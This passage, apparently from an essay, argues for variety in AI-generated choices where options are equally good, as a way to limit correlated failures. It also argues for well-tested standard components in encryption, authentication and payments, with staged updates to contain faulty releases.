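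Dong and Yakura suggest rewarding original contributions instead of efficient ones. This could fail in the same way as the reward for unusual word sequences if applicants just describe a standard plan in unusual terms, so a funder would have to check that the approach itself is different. The funder would also have to pay for well-run attempts that fail, or applicants would go back to the safest plan.

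AI companies have their own reason to invest in variety. Models can improve by learning from their own attempts, and *PRISM* notes that this improvement stalls when the attempts are all versions of the same solution. But a company could train on varied attempts and still sell a product that gives every customer the most likely answer.

Variety doesn't make the user worse off when two options are equally good. An AI advisor could then pick one at random, so that a failure of one option would affect only about half of the users. The options have to be equal in practice, including how easily the user can get support and how well AI works with each. If one is riskier, the advisor should tell the user, because otherwise the user would be part of an experiment without knowing it.

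### Where everyone should use the same thing

Asking an AI for answers with a probability below 10% makes sense for a product name, but it would be a bad way to choose encryption. Experts have spent years trying to break the standard encryption methods, whereas an unusual one may have a flaw that nobody has looked for. Programs also need a common method to communicate, as when a browser connects to a bank.

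The same caution applies to login systems and payments. When an agent writes its own login system, as Claude Fable 5 did, no outside expert has tested the code. It may not offer much protection from correlated failure either, because separately written programs often share mistakes.

Organizations that use the same component can still update it at different times. They can install an update on a few computers first and wait before installing it on the rest, which limits the damage from a faulty release like CrowdStrike's. Where a simultaneous failure would be especially dangerous, as with all the hospitals in a region, it may be worth dividing them between two well-tested products. This would protect them better than a single product would, and no hospital would have to rely on something experimental.
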